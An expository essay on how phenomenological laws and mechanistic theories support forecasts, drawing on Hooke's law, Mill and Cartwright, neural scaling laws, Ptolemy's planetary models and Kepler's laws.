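# Phenomenological laws and mechanistic theories as bases for forecasting, from Kepler to neural scaling laws

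## Laws that describe and theories that explain

A phenomenological law describes how observed quantities vary together without explaining what produces the pattern. A mechanistic theory describes the parts and processes that produce a pattern and lets researchers derive the pattern from them. Either can be the basis of a forecast. Early astronomers predicted eclipses from the intervals at which they recurred, long before anyone could explain those intervals, and much of physics began the same way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm among the regularities that researchers found by measurement before they understood them.

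The error of a large neural network falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge it and train it on more data, and they use the curve to decide how to allocate their computing budgets. Nobody has yet explained why the curve has this shape. Whether the lack of an explanation should lower confidence in such a curve is an old question, and most of the evidence comes from outside computing.

### A spring and its atoms

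Under Hooke's law, the force on a spring is proportional to the change in its length: F = kx, where k is a constant for that spring. *Young's modulus, Hooke's law and material properties*, from a physics course at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), demonstrates this with a ruler and a spring balance. The experimenter applies a known force, measures the change in length and plots the pairs, which fall on a straight line. The procedure uses no information about the steel. The line holds for the fitted range, meaning the span of values and conditions that the data cover, but it can fail outside that range. In the same experiment, once the spring has shortened by about 10 cm, its coils touch and further force hardly shortens it, which a line fitted only to smaller forces would not predict.

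The mechanistic account starts from forces between atoms. In the usual philosophical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* sets out, a mechanism explains the behaviour of a whole by the organization and activities of its components. Here the components are atoms that attract each other when slightly too far apart and repel each other steeply when too close. UNSW represents this with the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard approximate formula for the energy U of two atoms at a distance r:

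U(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

The constant ε sets the strength of the bond and σ its length scale. The force is the slope of this energy curve with its sign reversed, and it is zero at r₀ ≈ 1.12σ, the separation of the unstressed atoms. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so close to r₀ the force is nearly proportional to the displacement, which is Hooke's law. The same energy curve gives the material's stiffness. If each bond occupies a cross-section of area y², the Young's modulus (force per unit area divided by proportional stretch) is 72ε/(r₀y²).

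So the derivation yields both the law and the point where it stops working, which UNSW puts at deformations of a few percent. For this potential, the linear law overestimates the force by 11% at a stretch of 1%, and by about two thirds at 5%. The attraction peaks at a stretch of roughly 11%, beyond which the bond breaks. The derivation also accounts for an apparent counterexample, a steel spring that lengthens by many percent and still obeys the law. The spring's shape turns a long extension into slight bending, so no part of the steel stretches by more than 1%.

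Stretching rubber mostly straightens tangled molecules and hardly changes the distances between atoms. A molecule can bend into many shapes but has only one fully straight shape, so random thermal motion favours the shorter state, and does so more strongly in warmer rubber. Polymers therefore often contract when heated, whereas most solids expand. A steel wire and a rubber strip can both follow F = kx for small forces and still respond to heat in opposite directions, so a forecaster could not predict either response from the formula alone.

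Mechanistic theories don't always forecast better than phenomenological laws. An ordinary piece of metal yields long before an 11% stretch because defects in the crystal let layers of atoms slide over one another, and a model of two atoms has no defects. A mechanistic theory that omits a process can therefore derive the wrong limit.

### A difference of degree

The atomic account also relies on a fitted curve. According to UNSW, the repulsive term in the Lennard-Jones formula is used because it is convenient to differentiate and rises steeply enough. Explanations normally go down a level or two and then stop at something the theorist takes as given.

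Mechanistic theories vary greatly in depth. In *The Character of Physical Law*, the physicist Richard Feynman gives an easy case, Faraday's law of electrolysis, under which the amount of material that a current deposits is proportional to the charge that passes. The mechanism is almost just counting. If each atom needs one electron to be deposited, the number of atoms deposited equals the number of electrons that arrive.

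Gravitation is the hard case because Newton's theory explains Kepler's laws of planetary motion but includes no mechanism for gravity itself. In the *General Scholium*, an appendix added to the *Principia* in 1713, Newton wrote that gravity accounted for the motions of the heavens and the sea, but that he had not assigned its cause, and "I frame no hypotheses". Feynman describes one attempt to supply a mechanism, in which fast particles fly through space from every direction and the Sun blocks a few of them. The Earth then receives slightly fewer hits from the Sun's side, which pushes it toward the Sun. The push weakens with the square of the distance because the Sun's apparent area does, so this simple mechanism gives the right law. But a moving Earth would also run into more particles in front than behind, as a runner does with rain, and the drag would have slowed it in its orbit long ago.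 Feynman knew of no other mechanism that did better.

"Phenomenological" is therefore best taken as a relative term. Kepler's laws are phenomenological compared with Newton's theory, and Newton's law of force is phenomenological compared with whatever produces gravity. Astronomers made forecasts with Newton's theory even though it did not explain what produces gravity. For a forecaster, the useful question is whether the deeper account identifies the conditions on which the pattern depends, so that someone can check whether they will still hold.

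### How far a law can be carried

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill centered his account of empirical laws on that question in *A System of Logic* (1843). He used "empirical law" for a regularity that observation has established but that careful people hesitate to apply to cases very different from those observed, because they see no reason why it should hold. Mill presumed that such a law follows from deeper laws, though nobody has yet worked out how. Once someone does, it becomes a derivative law with a known derivation.

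The hesitation comes from what Mill called collocation, the particular arrangement in which causes happen to exist. Most regularities depend on this arrangement as well as on the laws of the causes. The planets follow closed orbits because of both the Sun's attraction and the speed they started with. Had they started fast enough, they would have swung past the Sun on open curves and never returned, even under the same attraction. Mill argued that arrangements follow no law of their own, so finding one in one place is no evidence that it exists elsewhere. Someone who has only an empirical law cannot tell whether it depends on an arrangement, or on which one, so the law deserves trust only within the limits of time, place and circumstance in which people have observed it. Mill's example is coal. Even if every coal bed on Earth rested on certain kinds of rock, we could not conclude that coal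 on the Moon would too, because the original materials might have settled there in another order.

Mill did accept that empirical laws could be applied to nearby cases. After five thousand years of sunrises, even someone who knew nothing of the Earth's rotation would be justified in expecting another tomorrow, since whatever causes them has evidently persisted. Someone who knows the causes can forecast further ahead, because they can ask whether anything is on its way to stop the rotation or put out the Sun. But Mill thought that even this inference becomes far from conclusive over twenty thousand years.

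Knowing the cause of a regularity can also show that it will end sooner than its record suggests. Mill imagined a person who lives within earshot of Niagara but has never seen it, and who supposes that the sound will last forever. Someone who knows that the sound comes from water wearing away a ledge of rock can estimate when it will end. This is probably the most useful point in Mill's account for people who work with trends, since they, like the listener, have a long, steady record to go on.

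Smoothness still counts for something. Where a quantity grows gradually and by a regular rule, Mill took this as a sign of one cause acting continuously, and he trusted such a series more than a mere coincidence of arrangement like the order of rock layers. A tree that grows from half an inch to a hundred feet was the example. (Trees also stop growing, which nobody could learn from the first few feet.)

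Mill's argument concerns what a person is entitled to believe. It does not show how often empirical laws fail outside their limits, or that laws derived from causes are more accurate within them. On accuracy, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright nearly reversed Mill's emphasis. Her essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, from the book *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), argues that the fundamental laws of physics are false as descriptions of what things do. The law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but if the masses also carry electric charge, the actual force is different. For two electrons, the electrical repulsion is about 4 × 10⁴² times the gravitational attraction, by Feynman's figure. Adding "if no other forces act" makes the law true, but irrelevant to nearly every complicated case that people want to understand.

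The carbon atom illustrates the argument in more detail. Physicists calculate its lowest energy in stages. Treating the repulsion among the electrons as an average gives a single level. Correcting for the difference between the average and the exact repulsion gives three levels, and including the interaction between each electron's spin and its orbit gives five, the number the atom actually has. The first two results are steps in a good explanation, but neither describes a real carbon atom, whereas a table of measured levels is correct as it stands. As Cartwright sums up the view, fundamental laws describe idealized objects in models, while phenomenological laws can be true of actual cases.

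Engineers use Fick's, Fourier's and Ohm's laws for diffusion, heat flow and electric current. These simple rules relate a flow to whatever drives it, and engineers use them because the deeper equations of statistical mechanics are usually too complicated to solve. One engineer Cartwright consulted guessed that available statistical-mechanical methods could not handle 90% of engineering systems.

Many philosophers reject the larger claim. Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends the view, standard among physicists for a century or more, that fundamental laws accurately describe all things at all times and places. If that is right, Cartwright's hard cases show that it is difficult to calculate with several causes at once, not that the laws are false. Forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because they can use a fitted rule when nobody can solve the laws for the system at hand, whether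 or not those laws are true.

Cartwright's own examples nevertheless support Mill's warning. Fick's law relates the flow of a substance to differences in its concentration. In a liquid whose temperature also varies, the temperature differences cause an additional flow, called the Soret effect, and Fick's law needs an extra term. Cartwright concedes that each of the engineers' laws holds only while one kind of cause is at work. So a phenomenological law can describe a real case better than the fundamental theory does and still fail when a second kind of cause is also at work.

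### Three kinds of forecast

Mill and Cartwright disagree less than they seem to, because they have different forecasts in mind. Suppose someone has measured a steel spring under loads from 0 to 10 newtons.

A forecast for 6.5 newtons lies within the fitted range, so the measurements on either side constrain it. A fitted line will usually do at least as well as a calculation from atoms, which needs values for ε and σ and the exact shape of the coils. Cartwright's case for phenomenological laws is strongest for forecasts of this kind.

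A forecast for 40 newtons goes beyond the fitted range under the same conditions, with more weight on the same spring in the same room. It assumes that the relation keeps the same form. That may be true over an enormous span, but the data cannot confirm it, and sometimes a large enough change in one variable is enough to introduce a new process, as when the coils of a compressed spring meet. A mechanistic theory can help by predicting where this will happen. Forecasts of trends over time always extrapolate at least this far, since the future lies outside every record.

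F = kx has no term for temperature or material, so using the fitted law to forecast how the spring will behave in a furnace, or how a spring of another material will behave, means assuming that the change makes no difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes prediction from explanation with the example of a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but plays no part in causing it. The prediction works as long as the weather is what moves the needle. If someone pumps air out of the instrument's case, the reading will fall in the same way without a storm.

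The 40-newton forecast and the furnace forecast are both extrapolations, since each concerns something outside the fitted range. They should still be treated separately, because a law can get one right and the other wrong. The boundary between the two kinds of forecast is often a matter of judgement.

### Power laws, loss and compute

Many of the laws that forecasters extrapolate are power laws, relations of the form y = a·xᵇ. The power b is the exponent. Take y = 10·x^(−0.3), and let x grow tenfold at each step:

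| x | y | log₁₀ x | log₁₀ y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 3 | 0.1 |

In the power law y = 10x^(−0.3), each tenfold increase in x roughly halves y. On ordinary axes, the points form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, they lie on a straight line, because log₁₀ y = 1 − 0.3·log₁₀ x, and the slope of the line is the exponent. People who suspect a power law therefore plot their data on logarithmic axes, where extending the trend feels natural because it requires only a ruler. Halving y takes about ten times as much x when the exponent is −0.3, but about a million times as much when it is −0.05.

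A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. Its penalty on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The loss is the average penalty, and lower is better. N is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

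Text is never wholly predictable, so researchers often assume that the loss approaches a floor, the irreducible loss E, as the model and the data grow. The excess loss is the amount above this floor. Suppose E is 2.0 and each tenfold increase in scale halves the excess, from 1.0 to 0.5 to 0.25. The excess then forms a straight line when plotted against scale on logarithmic axes, while the total loss, which falls from 3.0 to 2.5 to 2.25, forms a curve.

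A neural scaling law is a fitted relation, usually a power law, between a network's loss and N, D or C. At present, it is purely phenomenological. Simon and colleagues review several candidate explanations for the exponents, some based on the structure of the data and others on the network's design and training method, and find none that can reliably predict an exponent in realistic settings before anyone has measured it.

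## How Ptolemy's models predicted the planets

Around AD 150, Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria completed the *Almagest*, a treatise with a geometrical model for the Sun, the Moon and each of the five planets visible to the naked eye. Every model assumed a motionless Earth. Astronomers computed planetary positions from these models, or from close copies, for about 1,400 years. The forecasts were good even though the models arranged the planets incorrectly. Because we now know exactly why, the case is a good test of how much a successful forecast proves about a mechanism.

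The *Almagest* uses Ptolemy's circles only to represent motions and gives them no physical interpretation, as Linton's *The Ptolemaic universe* points out. Ptolemy treated them as real objects in a later book, the *Planetary Hypotheses*. Although the circles look like a mechanism, for a forecaster they worked as a phenomenological law, with a fixed geometrical form and numbers taken from observation.

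### The parts of the model

Ptolemy's models predicted a planet's longitude, its angle along the Sun's yearly path through the stars, measured from the Sun's position at the spring equinox. Mars usually moves eastward, faster in some parts of the zodiac than in others. About every 780 days it stops, moves backward (retrograde) for some weeks, and then resumes its eastward motion. The middle of the retrograde period always comes near opposition, when Mars is opposite the Sun in the sky.

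For an outer planet, Ptolemy began with a large circle, the deferent, with a radius of 60 units. Its centre O lies a little way from the Earth E, and O is midway between E and another point Q, the equant. A point C travels round the deferent so that the line from Q to C turns at a constant rate. From the Earth, C therefore seems to move slowly near its apogee, where it is farthest away, and quickly on the opposite side.

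C is the centre of a smaller circle, the epicycle, which carries Mars. When Mars passes through the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, its backward motion is faster than the forward motion of C, so an observer on Earth sees Mars reverse direction. The line from C to Mars always stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the mean Sun, an imaginary Sun that circles the sky at constant speed.

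| Parameter | Value for Mars | Observations that determine it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of C about the equant | 0.52406° a day | Two sightings centuries apart |
| Rate of Mars on the epicycle | 0.46158° a day | The same two sightings (the two rates add up to the Sun's) |
| Distances EO and OQ | 6 units each | Three oppositions |
| Longitude of the apogee | 115.5° | The same three oppositions |
| Radius of the epicycle | 39.5 units | One sighting away from opposition |

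Oppositions are useful because Mars then lies on the line from the Earth to C, so an observer sees it in the same direction as C, regardless of the epicycle's size. Three such directions, with their times, are enough to find three unknowns: the eccentricity (how far the Earth is off centre), the direction of the apogee and the starting position of C. The only remaining unknown is the epicycle's radius, which can be found from a single sighting at another time.

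The equant is the least obvious part of the model. Without it, an off-centre circle can reproduce the varying speed of C only if the Earth sits 12 units from the centre instead of 6. The distance to C then ranges from 48 to 72 units instead of from 54 to 66, so the apparent size of the epicycle varies too much. Evans (1984), in *On the function and the probable origin of Ptolemy's equant*, used the retrograde arcs of Mars to show that the model needs both the off-centre circle and the equant.

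Ptolemy held that a model should fit all the phenomena. Jones, in *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy's Harmonics and Almagest*, takes this to include observations not used to build the model. But Ptolemy's reports of his own checks are not always reliable. He wrote that he had obtained the planets' daily rates from pairs of dated observations. Jones and Duke, in *Ptolemy's Planetary Mean Motions Revisited*, show that the rates actually come from relations in rounder numbers, such as Mars completing 37 circuits of its epicycle in 79 years and about three days. Ptolemy had also published the same rates earlier with different eccentricities for Mercury and Saturn, which should have led to different rates. Jones and Duke conclude that he probably adjusted the observations to agree with rates he already had. The close agreement between observations and rates in those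 chapters therefore doesn't test the models, which have to be compared with where the planets actually were.

### Mars on 1 January 140

Ptolemy counted days from noon on 26 February 747 BC. His tables put the mean longitude of C, the centre of Mars's epicycle, at 3.5° at that moment, and Mars itself 327.2° round the epicycle. Noon in Alexandria on 1 January AD 140 came 323,555 days later. At 0.5240597° a day, C had moved 169,562.1° by then, which is 471 full turns and 2.1°, so its mean longitude was 5.7°. The same calculation for the epicycle puts Mars 272.3° round it.

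The Earth is at the origin, and the x-axis points toward the apogee, at longitude 115.5°. O is then at (6, 0) and Q at (12, 0). Seen from Q, C lies in the direction 5.7° − 115.5° = −109.8°. C is also 60 units from O, so it is at (−8.9, −58.1) and appears from the Earth at longitude 16.8°. The off-centre Earth and the equant together shift C's apparent longitude by 11°.

The line from C to Mars points toward longitude 5.7° + 272.3° = 278.0°, the longitude of the mean Sun, which is 162.5° from the apogee. Mars is 39.5 units from C in that direction, at (−46.6, −46.2). Seen from the Earth, Mars is −135.2° from the apogee, at longitude 340.3°.

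A calculation from modern orbital elements gives about 341.0°, so Ptolemy's model was off by roughly three quarters of a degree, or one and a half times the width of the full Moon. Without the eccentric centre and the equant, his model gives 333.0°, an error of eight degrees.

### Why the wrong mechanism worked

One can get from the Earth to Mars by going to the Sun and then from the Sun to Mars. Displacements can be added in either order, so one can also draw the Sun-to-Mars step first, starting from the Earth, and then add the Earth-to-Sun step. The first step then traces the deferent, and the second traces the epicycle. Fitzpatrick's *A Modern Almagest* uses this argument to answer the charge that epicycles were a clumsy fix. For an outer planet, the deferent represents the planet's orbit and the epicycle represents the Earth's, while for Mercury and Venus the roles are reversed.

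The fitted sizes confirm that Ptolemy's epicycles for the outer planets correspond to the Earth's orbit. He had measured the relative sizes of the orbits without knowing that the planets orbit the Sun. The radius of his epicycle for Mars is 39.5/60 = 0.658 of the deferent's, and the Earth's orbit is 0.656 of the size of Mars's. With the deferent's radius set to 60, the orbits give epicycle radii of 11.5 for Jupiter and 6.3 for Saturn. Ptolemy's values were 11.5 and 6.5.

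The equant works for a different reason. Planets move in slightly flattened ellipses and go faster when nearer the Sun, by a rule known as Kepler's area law. Let e be the eccentricity of the orbit, M an angle that grows at a constant rate from the planet's closest point to the Sun, and v the planet's actual direction as seen from the Sun. In radians, Kepler's rules give

v = M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M + …

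and a circle with an equant gives

v = M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M + …

The terms in e are identical. The largest disagreement is about e²/4 radians, which is 7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) for Mars (e ≈ 0.093), 2 for Jupiter and 3 for Saturn. The distances from the Sun also agree to first order in e. An ellipse departs from a circle only at second order, so the circular shape of Ptolemy's orbits added very little error to his predictions.

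Ptolemy was less careful with the Earth's orbit. The Earth's motion is also uneven, so the epicycle should have had its own off-centre circle and equant. Ptolemy gave it neither, which in effect replaced the true Sun with the mean Sun, as Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025) explains. In his model for the Sun itself, he left out the equant and compensated by doubling the eccentricity. That fits the lengths of the seasons but exaggerates the change in the Sun's distance.

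Ptolemy's mechanism was false as a whole, but it closely reproduced the two real motions that determine where a planet appears, the planet's and the Earth's around the Sun. The forecasts depended on those motions, so it made no difference to them whether the Earth or the Sun stood still.

### Measured errors

The solar model was the most accurate. Linton cites a maximum error of about 22 arcminutes in longitude for the version that Ptolemy took from Hipparchus, an astronomer of the second century BC. For the outer planets, the errors of 2 to 7 arcminutes given above are as seen from the Sun. They are larger as seen from the Earth. Mars, for example, can come almost four times as close to the Earth as to the Sun, so an error of 8 arcminutes can grow to about half a degree.

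Ptolemy's models were least accurate for Mercury, which has the most eccentric orbit of the five planets he knew (e ≈ 0.21). They represented an inner planet's orbit as an epicycle, which turns uniformly about its own centre. Even with ideal parameters, a plain epicycle of this kind can misplace Mercury by about 7.5°. Ptolemy added an extra moving circle for Mercury, partly to reproduce observations that were wrong. Venus was much easier to model because its orbit is nearly circular.

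The most famous failure was with Mars. In August 1593 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose instruments were the best in Europe, measured its longitude as 346°7½′. The Alfonsine Tables, a medieval set computed from Ptolemy's models, predicted 351°26′, more than five degrees too high. Tables based on Copernicus, who had put the Sun at the centre fifty years earlier, predicted 342°0′, about four degrees too low. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) shows that the errors of the Copernican tables peaked at nearly 5° every 32 years, when an opposition fell close to the point where Mars is nearest the Sun.

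Gingerich traced the whole error to a misplaced orbit for the Earth, which Kepler later corrected. Carman (2022), in *The Great Martian Catastrophe and how Tycho (Re-)fixed it*, attributes half a degree to the lack of Kepler's ellipse and area law, another half to the Earth's orbit, and the remaining 4° or so to a wrong longitude for Mars's apogee. This is plausible, because a 5° error in the apogee shifts Mars, near its closest point to the Sun, by about 1° as seen from the Sun and almost 4° as seen from the Earth. On Carman's account, a better fit of the same kind of model would have stayed within about a degree.

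Putting the Sun at the centre did not by itself improve the predictions. Gingerich's *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975) compared almanacs from before and after Copernicus with recomputed positions and found errors of about the same size in both. Copernicus's arrangement was closer to the truth, but he kept Ptolemy's treatment of the Earth's motion.

### Drift outside the fitted period

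Ptolemy's year was about six and a half minutes too long, so the error in his position for the Sun grew with time. He had accepted Hipparchus's value for the year and supported it with dates for three equinoxes and a solstice that were between 21 and 36 hours late. Swerdlow (2010), in *Tycho, Longomontanus, and Kepler on Ptolemy's Solar Observations and Theory*, calculates that Ptolemy's mean longitude for the Sun was already 1°5′ too low in AD 132 and fell behind by a further 26 arcminutes a century. Ptolemy used the Sun to help locate the Moon, the planets and the stars, so the error passed to their positions too. In the Mars example, his mean Sun is at 278.0°, while the correct figure is 279.1°.

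Without correction, the slip grows to about 7° by 1500. Part of it cancels for an observer who measures planets against the stars, because Ptolemy's star longitudes also slip, by 23 arcminutes a century. Predictions of equinoxes don't benefit from this cancellation.

Astronomers writing in Arabic noticed the discrepancies and measured the Sun again. They found a shorter year, a smaller solar eccentricity and an apogee that had moved. Around 900, al-Battānī took the new values as correct and Ptolemy's as mistaken. Others trusted both sets of observations, concluded that the quantities had changed over the centuries, and added mechanisms to produce the change. Copernicus did the same, with elaborate models for variations in the length of the year and the Sun's eccentricity. Some of the changes were real, but much of this machinery only reproduced old measurement errors. A forecaster who refits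 a law at intervals and gets different parameters each time must also decide whether the quantities changed or some measurements were wrong, and can't tell from the fitted values alone.

### Distances and phases

Ptolemy fitted his models to directions in the sky. Their implications for distance were a separate matter, and the Moon shows how badly these could turn out. Hipparchus's lunar model worked at new and full moon but not at half moon. Ptolemy repaired it with a device that pulls the Moon's epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, and the predicted longitudes improved. But in the repaired model the Moon's distance varies by a factor of 1.9, so its apparent diameter should nearly double. The observed change is 14%. (No telescope is needed to see that a half moon is not twice as wide as a full one.)

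Ptolemy's planetary models represented distances better than his lunar model did, up to a point. In his model of Mars, the planet's greatest distance is 60 + 6 + 39.5 = 105.5 units and its least is 60 − 6 − 39.5 = 14.5, a ratio of about 7 to 1, which is close to the real one. Unlike the Moon's device, which only imitated the angles, the two circles for Mars correspond to real orbits. Their proportions therefore gave nearly the right ratio of distances, even though Ptolemy had not fitted it.

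Ptolemy could not determine the scale of his models from the planets' longitudes. Rhodes explains in *Ptolemy's cosmos, to scale* that doubling both the deferent and the epicycle leaves a planet's path across the sky unchanged. Ptolemy therefore assumed that the planets' zones were stacked outward from the Moon with as little empty space as possible. This placed Venus between 166 and 1,079 Earth radii away and the Sun beyond 1,160.

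Ptolemy placed Venus always nearer to the Earth than the Sun. Because Venus also stays close to the Sun in the sky, most of its lit side would then always face away from the Earth, and it could never appear even half full. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus passes through a full range of phases, from a thin crescent to a nearly complete disc. This ruled out Ptolemy's placement of Venus but not his predictions of its longitude, because enlarging both of its circles in the same proportion until the epicycle is centred on the Sun leaves those predictions unchanged.

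Tycho had tried a similar test with Mars in the 1580s. In Ptolemy's stacking, Mars never comes closer to Earth than the Sun does, while in Copernicus's system it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Tycho tried to measure the difference from the shift in Mars's position between evening and morning, as the sky's daily turning changes the observer's line of sight. In 1587 he thought he had succeeded, but then discovered that his result came from a faulty correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere. The Sun was in fact about 20 times as far away as astronomers believed, so the shift was too small to detect with the naked eye. The two models predicted nearly the same positions despite placing Mars at very different distances, and even Tycho, the best observer of the age, could not choose between them by this test.

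### Could enough circles fit anything?

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1960 that a sufficiently long chain of epicycles can trace any orbit an astronomer might need, and the mathematics is sound. If points in the plane are written as complex numbers, each circle contributes a term c·e^(iωt). The sum of these terms is a Fourier series, which can approximate any smooth closed path as closely as one likes. Copernicus used the idea on a small scale when he replaced the equant with a minor epicycle that gives almost the same motion.

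Ptolemy's model of Mars has five parameters of its own (a rate, a starting position, an eccentricity, an apogee and an epicycle radius), and the Sun's motion determines the rest. A model with five parameters cannot match a planet's positions to within a degree or so through dozens of retrograde loops unless its form is close to something real. If Ptolemy had used dozens of circles for Mars, each added circle would have brought three more parameters (a radius, a rate and a starting angle). A good fit to past positions would then have been no evidence that the circles corresponded to anything, and little reason to trust the model beyond the fitted range.

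Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables and found that they used one eccentric circle, one equant and one epicycle for each outer planet, with parameters almost all identical to Ptolemy's. He was testing the claim, common in popular histories, that astronomers kept adding circles until the system collapsed. One edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* put the total at forty to sixty epicycles for each planet by the thirteenth century. Gingerich also used the tables to generate three centuries of daily positions, which closely matched the almanacs of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful almanac-maker of the early sixteenth century. Stoeffler would presumably have used a better scheme with extra epicycles if one had existed. Counting only the circles needed for longitude, Ptolemy had 15 and Copernicus had 18. Astronomers also recorded few observations before 1450, so they had little data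 to fit additional circles to.

Gearhart (1985), in *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses*, calculated that fairly simple extensions of the circular models, some with only one or two extra epicycles, would have matched Tycho's observations in both longitude and latitude. Astronomers at the time could have done the mathematics. David Fabricius wrote to Kepler that a set of circles could match the observations of Mars as well as the ellipse did. Kepler left Fabricius's model out of his book because he wanted an orbit with a physical cause, and the circles had none.

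## Kepler's laws and what Newton's theory added

Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619:

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. (The foci are two points on the long axis, one on each side of the centre. If a is half the length of the long axis, each focus lies a distance ea from the centre, where e is the eccentricity.)
2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
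3. The square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of a, so a³/T² has the same value for every planet.

Kepler's laws are phenomenological. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived them, with small corrections, from a law of force. By then astronomers had been forecasting from the laws alone for sixty years, which makes it fairly easy to see what the theory added.

### Eight arcminutes

Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which were rarely off by more than 4 arcminutes and often off by about 1, according to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025). Tycho had also observed the planets throughout their orbits, whereas earlier astronomers observed them mainly at chosen moments such as oppositions.

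Kepler's first accurate model of Mars was Ptolemaic in form, a circle with an equant, but with the Sun where Ptolemy had put the Earth. Kepler saw no reason to put the circle's centre exactly halfway between the Sun and the equant, as Ptolemy's rule required, so he fitted its position to four oppositions by trial and error, which he said took at least seventy rounds. According to *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, from the website Kepler's Discovery, the fitted model matched all twelve oppositions in his table to about 2 arcminutes, the limit of observational accuracy at the time.

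Kepler then checked the distance from the Sun to Mars, which he could work out from the planet's apparent height above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit. The distances put the centre roughly halfway after all. But with the centre there, the predicted longitudes were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes.

No circle with an equant could get both the longitudes and the distances right. The formulas given earlier for the equant and for Kepler's ellipse first differ in the sin 2M term. Its coefficient is es for a circle with an equant, where s is the distance from the Sun to the centre as a fraction of the radius, and (5/4)e² for the true motion. To match the true motion, s would have to be 5e/4, which leaves 3e/4 between the centre and the equant. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) finds that this 5:3 split fits the longitudes best. But that split puts the centre e/4 too far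 from the Sun, which makes the distances at the two ends of the orbit wrong by about 2%.

Kepler remarked that Ptolemy had not claimed to be accurate to better than 10 arcminutes, so an error of 8 arcminutes would have given Ptolemy no reason to reject the model. Kepler trusted Tycho's observations and gave up the model. He wrote that the eight minutes "led the way to the reformation of all of astronomy".

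He was also lucky. As *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) points out, Tycho's data were precise enough to show that the orbit was not a circle but too coarse to show the pull of the other planets, which would have misled Kepler.

### A wrong physics and the right orbit

Kepler replaced the equant with a rule suggested by physics. Drawing on William Gilbert's book about magnets, he supposed that the Sun rotates and drives the planets around with a magnetic influence that weakens with distance, so a planet should move more slowly when it is farther away. If the planet's sideways speed at distance r is w, the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out a thin triangle of area ½rwt in a short time t. When w is proportional to 1/r, this area is the same everywhere on the orbit, which is the second law.

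On a circular orbit, the area law gave errors of about 8 arcminutes in the opposite direction from the equant's. Kepler then flattened the circle too much, which gave errors of about 8 arcminutes the other way. William Whewell, the nineteenth-century historian of science, describes these two attempts as the closest to the truth before the ellipse, which lies between them. The table gives k and the resulting error for each model.

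| Model of Mars's orbit | k | Largest error in longitude, seen from the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and equant, centre halfway | e² | about 7′ |
| Circle and equant, split 5:3 | 1.25e² | under 1′, but distances 2% out |
| Circle, area law | 1.5e² | about 7′, opposite direction |
| Ellipse flattened twice too much, area law | e² | about 7′ |
| Kepler's ellipse, area law | 1.25e² | none |

The differences in shape are tiny. The short axis of Mars's orbit is only 0.4% shorter than the long one.

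Kepler's physics was wrong. He believed that a planet would stop unless something kept pushing it along its path, and he explained the ellipse by giving each planet magnetic fibres that the Sun attracts on one half of the orbit and repels on the other. Yet these ideas led him to measure everything from the real Sun and to distrust the equant, an empty point that could not push anything. The Tufts University lecture notes *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) argue that he used physical plausibility to guard against rules that fit by accident. It's harder to say how much the physics contributed in practice, because his *Astronomia nova* (1609) reads like a record of the research as it happened, but other Tufts notes report that his manuscripts show a different route.

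Kepler's evidence for the ellipse came almost entirely from Mars. The orbits of Venus, Jupiter and Saturn are so nearly circular that Tycho's data could not distinguish ellipses from off-centre circles, and Kepler assumed that the other planets behaved like Mars. He found the third law in March 1618 by comparing the periods and distances of six planets. His explanation for it required a planet's density to fall as the inverse square root of its distance from the Sun. A seventh planet with some other density would have broken the law under this explanation, so Kepler had reason to doubt that the law would extend to new cases.

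### The Rudolphine Tables

To compute a planet's position from Kepler's laws, an astronomer converts the date into M, an angle that grows steadily with time, then solves M = E − e sin E for an angle E, where e is the orbit's eccentricity. E gives the planet's direction from the Sun. No finite algebraic formula gives E, so the astronomer guesses a value and corrects it repeatedly. For Mars an eighth of a period after its closest approach to the Sun, M is 45°, and successive guesses for E are 45°, 48.8° and 49.0°, after which the value barely changes. The planet has then moved about 53° around the Sun. Users disliked this procedure, and many looked for ways to avoid it.

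Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables* in 1627. He had already reported in the *Astronomia nova* (in a passage reprinted in Wisdom Home Schooling's *Brahe and Kepler*) that his calculations removed the Copernican tables' error for Mars in 1593. But 1593 fell within the period of Tycho's observations, which he had used to fit his model.

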